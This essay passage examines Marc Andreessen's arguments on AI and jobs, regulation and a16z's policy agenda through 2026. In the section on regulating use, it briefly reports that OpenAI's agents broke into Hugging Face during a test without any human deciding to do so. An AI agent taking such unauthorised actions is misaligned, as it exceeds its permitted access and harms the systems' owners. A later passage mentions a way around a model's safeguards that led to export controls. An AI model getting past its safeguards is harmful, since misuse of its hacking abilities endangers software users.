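Andreessen argues in both essays that AI won't leave people without work. In the June essay, he attacks the "lump of labor fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. When machines do a job more cheaply, prices fall, and people spend what they save on other things, which creates other jobs. He thinks this would hold even if machines replaced all existing human labor, because the surge in demand would create new industries. In the manifesto, he adds that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology", and that technology raises wages by making workers more productive.

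Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's explanation of why trade pays even when one side is better at everything. What counts is how much of one thing each side must give up to make another. Suppose that an AI and a person can each do coding or care work:

| | Coding per hour | Care per hour | Coding given up for one unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 units | 20 units | 5 units |
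| Person | 1 unit | 2 units | 0.5 units |

The AI is better at both coding and care, but it gives up ten times as much coding as the person does to produce each unit of care. If the person spends an hour producing two units of care, the AI is free to produce ten more units of coding. The person could get up to ten units of coding in exchange, but would have produced only one by coding for that hour. Andreessen is right that both sides gain.

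Comparative advantage guarantees that there is something worth trading, but whether a person can live on the wage depends on how scarce AI is. Suppose an AI produces 20 units of care an hour and a person produces two. If anyone can rent unlimited AI hours for $1 each, care from an AI costs five cents a unit. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the same care, so the person earns at most $0.10 an hour. If AI hours are so scarce that buyers bid the price up to $500, the same person can earn $50 an hour.

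Andreessen could reply that human wants are infinite, so demand for AI will always exceed supply. But if companies can keep adding chips and power plants, competition pushes the price of an AI hour down toward the cost of supplying it, however much people want. He could also reply that prices would fall along with wages. That would help with anything AI makes cheaply, but people also need land to live on and energy to heat their homes, and data centers would be bidding for both. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which working horses could have kept their jobs after engines arrived, but it was too low to cover their feed.

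Marginal productivity, the theory Andreessen uses to explain wages, has the same gap. He told Pethokoukis that a rival will hire away a worker who is paid less than he adds to a business. But in the example, every rival would also offer $0.10, because that is all the worker adds when AI is so cheap. Technology raises wages when it helps people do their work and can lower them when it does the work instead. Over 300 years the first effect has mostly been stronger, as Andreessen says, but workers sometimes waited a long time for higher wages. In Britain, real wages grew much more slowly than output per worker for decades after 1780.

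People do have advantages that horses lacked. They vote, many own shares or houses, and some customers will pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. They could also vote themselves an income, but Andreessen rejects the best-known version, a universal basic income, writing that it would turn people into "zoo animals". On the October episode, Horowitz compared it to Native American reservations, where he believed each resident received $65,000 a year. Most tribes make no such payments. One that does, the Eastern Band of Cherokee, began sharing its casino profits in the 1990s. The economist Randall Akee and his colleagues found that children in the poorest families went on to get more schooling and commit fewer minor crimes. If wages did collapse, Andreessen's position would rule out one of the simplest ways to share the abundance he promises.

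Andreessen's prediction of no mass unemployment has held up so far, and wages have not collapsed. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while data centers have added construction jobs. By comparison, US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

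White-collar employment looks weaker. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring, and the researchers name AI only as a possible reason for it. None of these figures shows what would happen if AI could do nearly everything a person can at almost no cost.

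### Speeding up the defenses first

Some people who like most of the manifesto still reject its position on AI. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of its statements but objected to accelerationism when it came to AI's existential risk, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours, and he doubted that the pursuit of profit would lead to the right technologies.

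He called his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. He proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and doing so before dangerous technologies mature. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software that programmers can prove secure, and tools that help people judge what is true online. Better air filters would make an engineered virus less deadly whether a terrorist or an AI released it, and nobody would need to decide who may be trusted with powerful technology.

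Andreessen would probably welcome all of these. In the June essay he wants governments and companies to use AI for defense, and on the October episode he called technology "our friend" in preparing for disasters. He and Buterin differ over when to deal with the risks. On the episode, Andreessen described his approach as accelerating technology as much as possible and dealing with the issues as they arise. That works when the first serious failure is small enough to learn from. Buterin wants the defenses in place beforehand, in case the first failure is too big for that.

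D/acc has weaknesses too. Many tools, such as programs that find security flaws, help attackers as well as defenders. People may also spend too little on protection that mostly benefits their neighbors, so someone has to fund it deliberately. And air filters and secure software might not stop an AI far more capable than the people it was working against. Because of this last problem, Buterin also proposed a way to slow AI development. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested building controls into AI chips that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if stronger safeguards, such as legal liability, were not enough.

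## From the essays to the show's AI policy

Andreessen thinks laws restricting AI would do harm even if the people asking for them were right about the danger. His argument in the June essay uses an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both favor restrictions on selling alcohol. Baptists make the moral case for the restrictions because they want people to drink less, while bootleggers profit from having less competition from legal sellers.

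In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear a catastrophe. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government let only a few approved companies sell AI. He expects the bootleggers to win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. The result would be regulatory capture, in which established firms use rules meant to restrain them to keep out newcomers. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks took over the reform and are now much bigger.

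This worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford lawyers that a startup can't, and Altman had asked Congress for licensing only weeks before the essay. But knowing who gains from a rule doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and Andreessen admits that the Baptists are sometimes right. Lighter rules may help smaller firms compete, but banking also shows that they don't make those firms safe. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for midsize banks, a change that Silicon Valley Bank had lobbied for, and the bank collapsed five years later.

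### The five-part plan

The June essay ends by arguing that large AI companies and startups should both build AI as fast as they can, with no government protection for either. It calls for no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It also calls for governments and companies to use AI to defend against misuse, and for the West to beat China to global dominance in AI.

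Most of this reappeared in 2024. In April, Horowitz and Andreessen recorded *Politics & the Future of Tech* (2024), an episode about regulation. On July 5 they published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They wrote that bad government policy was now the biggest threat to startups, and promised to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, whatever their party.

| The plan of June 2023 | Where it came up in 2024 |
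|---|---|
| Large companies build freely but get no protected cartel | The April episode, on how Big Tech's political interests conflict with progress; the July episode's attack on an "OPEC of AI" |
| Startups compete without protection or subsidy | The Little Tech Agenda, on established firms that use government against startups |
| Open source faces no restrictions | The April episode, on the need for decentralized AI |
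| AI defends against misuse | The July episode has a related idea, that government should regulate problems once they appear |
| The West beats China | The July episode, where Horowitz endorses Trump's view that America has to win |

In the June essay, Andreessen calls the big AI companies "jewels of modern capitalism", but a year later the show mostly portrayed them as villains.

The third and fifth parts of the plan also conflict. Chinese developers can download an American open model as easily as anyone else, so each release helps the rival that Andreessen considers the greatest danger. He would answer that nobody can contain code anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* offers a better answer, that China is itself using open models to spread its technology abroad. If Americans stopped releasing theirs, the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones.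 That is a good reason to have American open models, but it only weakly supports exempting every one of them from every rule, however dangerous the model is.

### The July 2024 episode

The firm posted *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) on July 16, three days after a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania. Over about 90 minutes, the two men explained why they were endorsing Trump, and Horowitz apologized to his mother.

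AI was one of three reasons, and apparently not the decisive one. Fortune reported on July 17 that Andreessen's "final straw" was a Biden proposal to tax the unrealized gains of people worth more than $100 million. He said it would force founders to sell off their companies piece by piece and would end venture capital. The third reason was the government's treatment of cryptocurrency, in which a16z is a major investor.

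On AI, they criticized the executive order Biden signed in October 2023. Andreessen said it would create "an OPEC of AI straight out of the gate", meaning a cartel of a few giant companies, and wondered whether the cause was ignorance or malevolence.

The order's text doesn't support this. It required companies to report to the government any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order didn't require a license or stop anyone from training or releasing a model. No publicly known model had reached the main threshold when Biden signed it, and few startups could have paid for a training run that big. The order also directed agencies to promote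 competition in AI. It deferred the question of open models for further study, and two weeks after the episode the Commerce Department advised against restricting them for the time being.

Andreessen was describing the order itself, not predicting future rules. He and Horowitz could reasonably have worried about future rules, since officials can lower a threshold or turn a reporting rule into a license.

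In the story that people remember best, Andreessen said the two men had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, could lead to banning kinds of mathematics. He said an official replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, and would do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen called this a verbatim quotation.

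Horowitz told the story differently in February 2026, in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He said he had argued that restricting models meant outlawing math, and that the official had answered, "Yes, we can do that", and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. The official makes a threat in Andreessen's version, but in Horowitz's he could just be saying what the law allows, in answer to a provocative argument. Neither account names him. The remark is plausible because the government did classify much nuclear research, but Biden's order contained no plan to classify mathematics.

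Andreessen went further that December, telling the journalist Bari Weiss that his meetings in May had been "absolutely horrifying" and had left him believing that officials wanted government control of AI, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). Altman, who had his own dealings with the administration, soon disputed this account (TechCrunch, *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings*). In March 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's story and added that some of Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that Sacks's post drew nearly 60 million views.

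In July 2024, Horowitz argued that Biden was trying to restrict AI too early. He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. Officials were worried about a sentient model, he said, but "nobody has built anything anywhere that's on the way to sentience". Mike Masnick quotes the argument at length in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile Techdirt article from June 2026. Horowitz's point about sentience repeats the toaster argument and its flaw, since an AI system doesn't need feelings to do damage. The car comparison doesn't help him much either, because American carmakers have to certify that a car meets federal safety standards before they sell it.

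Andreessen preferred Trump's view, which he had heard over a three-hour dinner at Trump's golf club in New Jersey. He recalled Trump saying that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win" because a world in which China won would be very bad. Andreessen had spent much of the June essay arguing that fear of AI was irrational, but he evidently accepted Trump's fear because he agreed with the conclusion Trump drew from it.

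Andreessen also read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's order. Masnick writes that Trump had rewritten part of the platform after the dinner, but the passages he quotes show only that the three men discussed it and that Trump confirmed it. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. By then Andreessen had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press.

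### Regulating use instead of development

The distinction between a technology and its applications became a16z's main rule for AI policy, which is to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. The rule follows from the June essay, because if AI is only a tool, any harm is the fault of whoever misuses it. Andreessen says the law already covers the misuse, since hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are all crimes. He couldn't think of a proposed bad use that wasn't illegal, and if one turned up, he says, the government could ban it. He also thinks stopping the spread of AI would take a world government that watched every computer.

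This works well for ordinary crime. The police don't need a new law about chatbots to arrest a fraudster who uses one. It works badly when the harm is too great or too fast for punishment to matter. Making a bioweapon has been illegal for decades, but prosecuting the culprit wouldn't bring back the victims, and some attackers don't expect to survive. The developer of an open model also can't recall the copies.

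A similar case came up in spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software. ProPublica obtained a recording of a mid-May meeting at Microsoft and described it in an article that Techdirt republished. In April alone the model had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, a program that governments and companies use to manage documents, and Microsoft couldn't fix flaws as fast as the model found them. At the meeting, an engineer asked whether a release on June 1 would mean that adversaries had the bugs on June 2, and colleagues said yes.

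Andreessen could claim this as a success, since his plan proposed using AI for defense. But the defenders had a head start only because Anthropic held the model back. A law that regulates only how AI is used gives companies no reason to delay releasing a model, and a competitor in a hurry might not do so.

The rule also depends on there being a guilty user. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents did the hacking during a test. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and Techdirt reports that commentators generally think it probably doesn't apply, partly because no human decided to break in. In a case about a shopping agent that Amazon wanted to block, a federal appeals court also said that the law concerns access by a person and that the agent was a tool. So hacking, Andreessen's first example, may not be a crime when an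 AI agent does it unprompted. Congress could fix that by making developers responsible for their agents, but that would mean regulating developers.

In July 2024, Horowitz said that when things started happening that needed regulation, the government should regulate them. By that standard, the break-ins of 2026 are a reason to start regulating.

### The investors' own interests

Andreessen suggests in the June essay that anyone who draws a salary or grant for spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. One of his example links leads to a Stanford page about a report on both AI's progress and its risks. Jacobs, the scholar who annotated the essay, followed the link and called Andreessen's description a lie.

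Andreessen has much more money at stake in AI policy than a university researcher does. He also sits on the board of Meta, which was giving away its AI models when he wrote the essay and stood to gain from a rule that left open source alone. In July 2023 he complained on another a16z podcast that "big companies" wanted a government-protected cartel. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reported that a spokesperson for the firm wouldn't say which companies he meant.

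Andreessen argued against a cartel even though a16z owned part of OpenAI, which would probably have been a member, and that counts in his favor. But a16z makes most of its money from startups, and nearly everything in the plan would help them. By his own test, we should treat him as a probable bootlegger and check his claims. Some of what he says, such as his warning about capture, is sound, but his description of Biden's order is inaccurate.

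Yandle's idea also applies to people who oppose regulation. Companies can profit from the absence of a rule as well as from a rule, and they can find sincere believers in free markets to make the moral case against regulation. In May 2026, Trump was considering an order to set up government testing of advanced models. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, helped talk him out of signing it.

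### In power, 2025 and 2026

After the election, Andreessen spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago advising Trump, according to an interviewer for the Hoover Institution. His ideas had other supporters in the administration. Sacks made the bootleggers argument when he accused a "doomer industrial complex" of fearmongering to capture regulation, an accusation that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls.

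With Biden's order gone, the debate over AI rules moved to the states. At least 38 of them had passed an AI law by late 2025, according to NYU Stern's *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*. The firm wanted a single federal law to override state rules on AI development, because a startup can't easily comply with 50 sets of them. NYU Stern concedes that problem but objects to removing the state laws without replacing them. California's law, the best known, also burdens Little Tech less than the firm's argument implies, because it covers only developers of very large models and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

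The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against big technology companies, predicted that Democratic states would keep legislating anyway.

The firm also put money into elections. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group started with more than $100 million in commitments and favors one national AI policy over state laws. Although the firm had championed Little Tech, another of the group's main backers was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies.

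In early June 2026, Trump reversed course and signed an order to set up testing of new models that was supposed to be voluntary. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that the apparent cause was a narrow way around the models' safeguards that Amazon had found. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials allowed a general release after more tests, according to This Week in Startups' *Better Call Sol*.

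Biden's order had never stopped a company from releasing a model. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's first AI policy, said the voluntary program had turned into a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the government. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* is somewhat gleeful about the irony. But Sacks, who had left his post by then, defended the controls. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) quotes his argument for acting before a crime occurs: Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the wrong people would get Mythos's hacking abilities.

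The June controls are evidence for both sides of the argument about development. They suggest that even officials who despise "doomers" will want to stop a release if a model looks dangerous enough. They also support a16z's fear of how officials might use the power to stop releases when no published standard limits them.

Masnick wrote on June 29 that Andreessen and Horowitz had cared about access to the president all along. He also wrote that there had been only "crickets" from them, which is too strong. *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026) includes Andreessen among the people who responded, and Coinlive describes a post of his from about that time. In it he joked that AI regulators would have banned the horse-drawn carriage, then ironically described the order and safety that regulation would bring, along with a huge compliance industry. According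 to Coinlive, he drew no single conclusion. The post was much milder than "absolutely horrifying". Adam Thierer, a libertarian who also opposes heavy regulation, was plainer. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, he said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic".

Masnick's second claim is harder to judge. The two men complained on the July 2024 episode that Biden wouldn't meet them, and they enjoyed Trump's company. But they had been making the same case about AI since 2023, before they had that access, and they had given tax and cryptocurrency as reasons too. Their mild reaction in 2026 could reflect a wish to stay on good terms with the president, or a judgment that he was still better for their business overall.

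They were more direct about open source. In July, Horowitz and colleagues discussed the push to restrict it, and a16z was one of 35 companies behind a July 24 open letter to Washington supporting open models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* called signing the letter a selfish act that also happened to serve consumers. In August, the White House showed AI companies a new testing framework under which they could submit models up to 30 days before release. The framework would reportedly leave out open models, as a16z wanted. But officials kept the criteria secret, and Techdirt relays the complaint that this favors large companies over startups.

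On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Startups can still release models without signing it, so the accord isn't the cartel that Andreessen warned about in 2023. It would be closer to one if the government made the commitments compulsory and only the largest companies could afford to comply.
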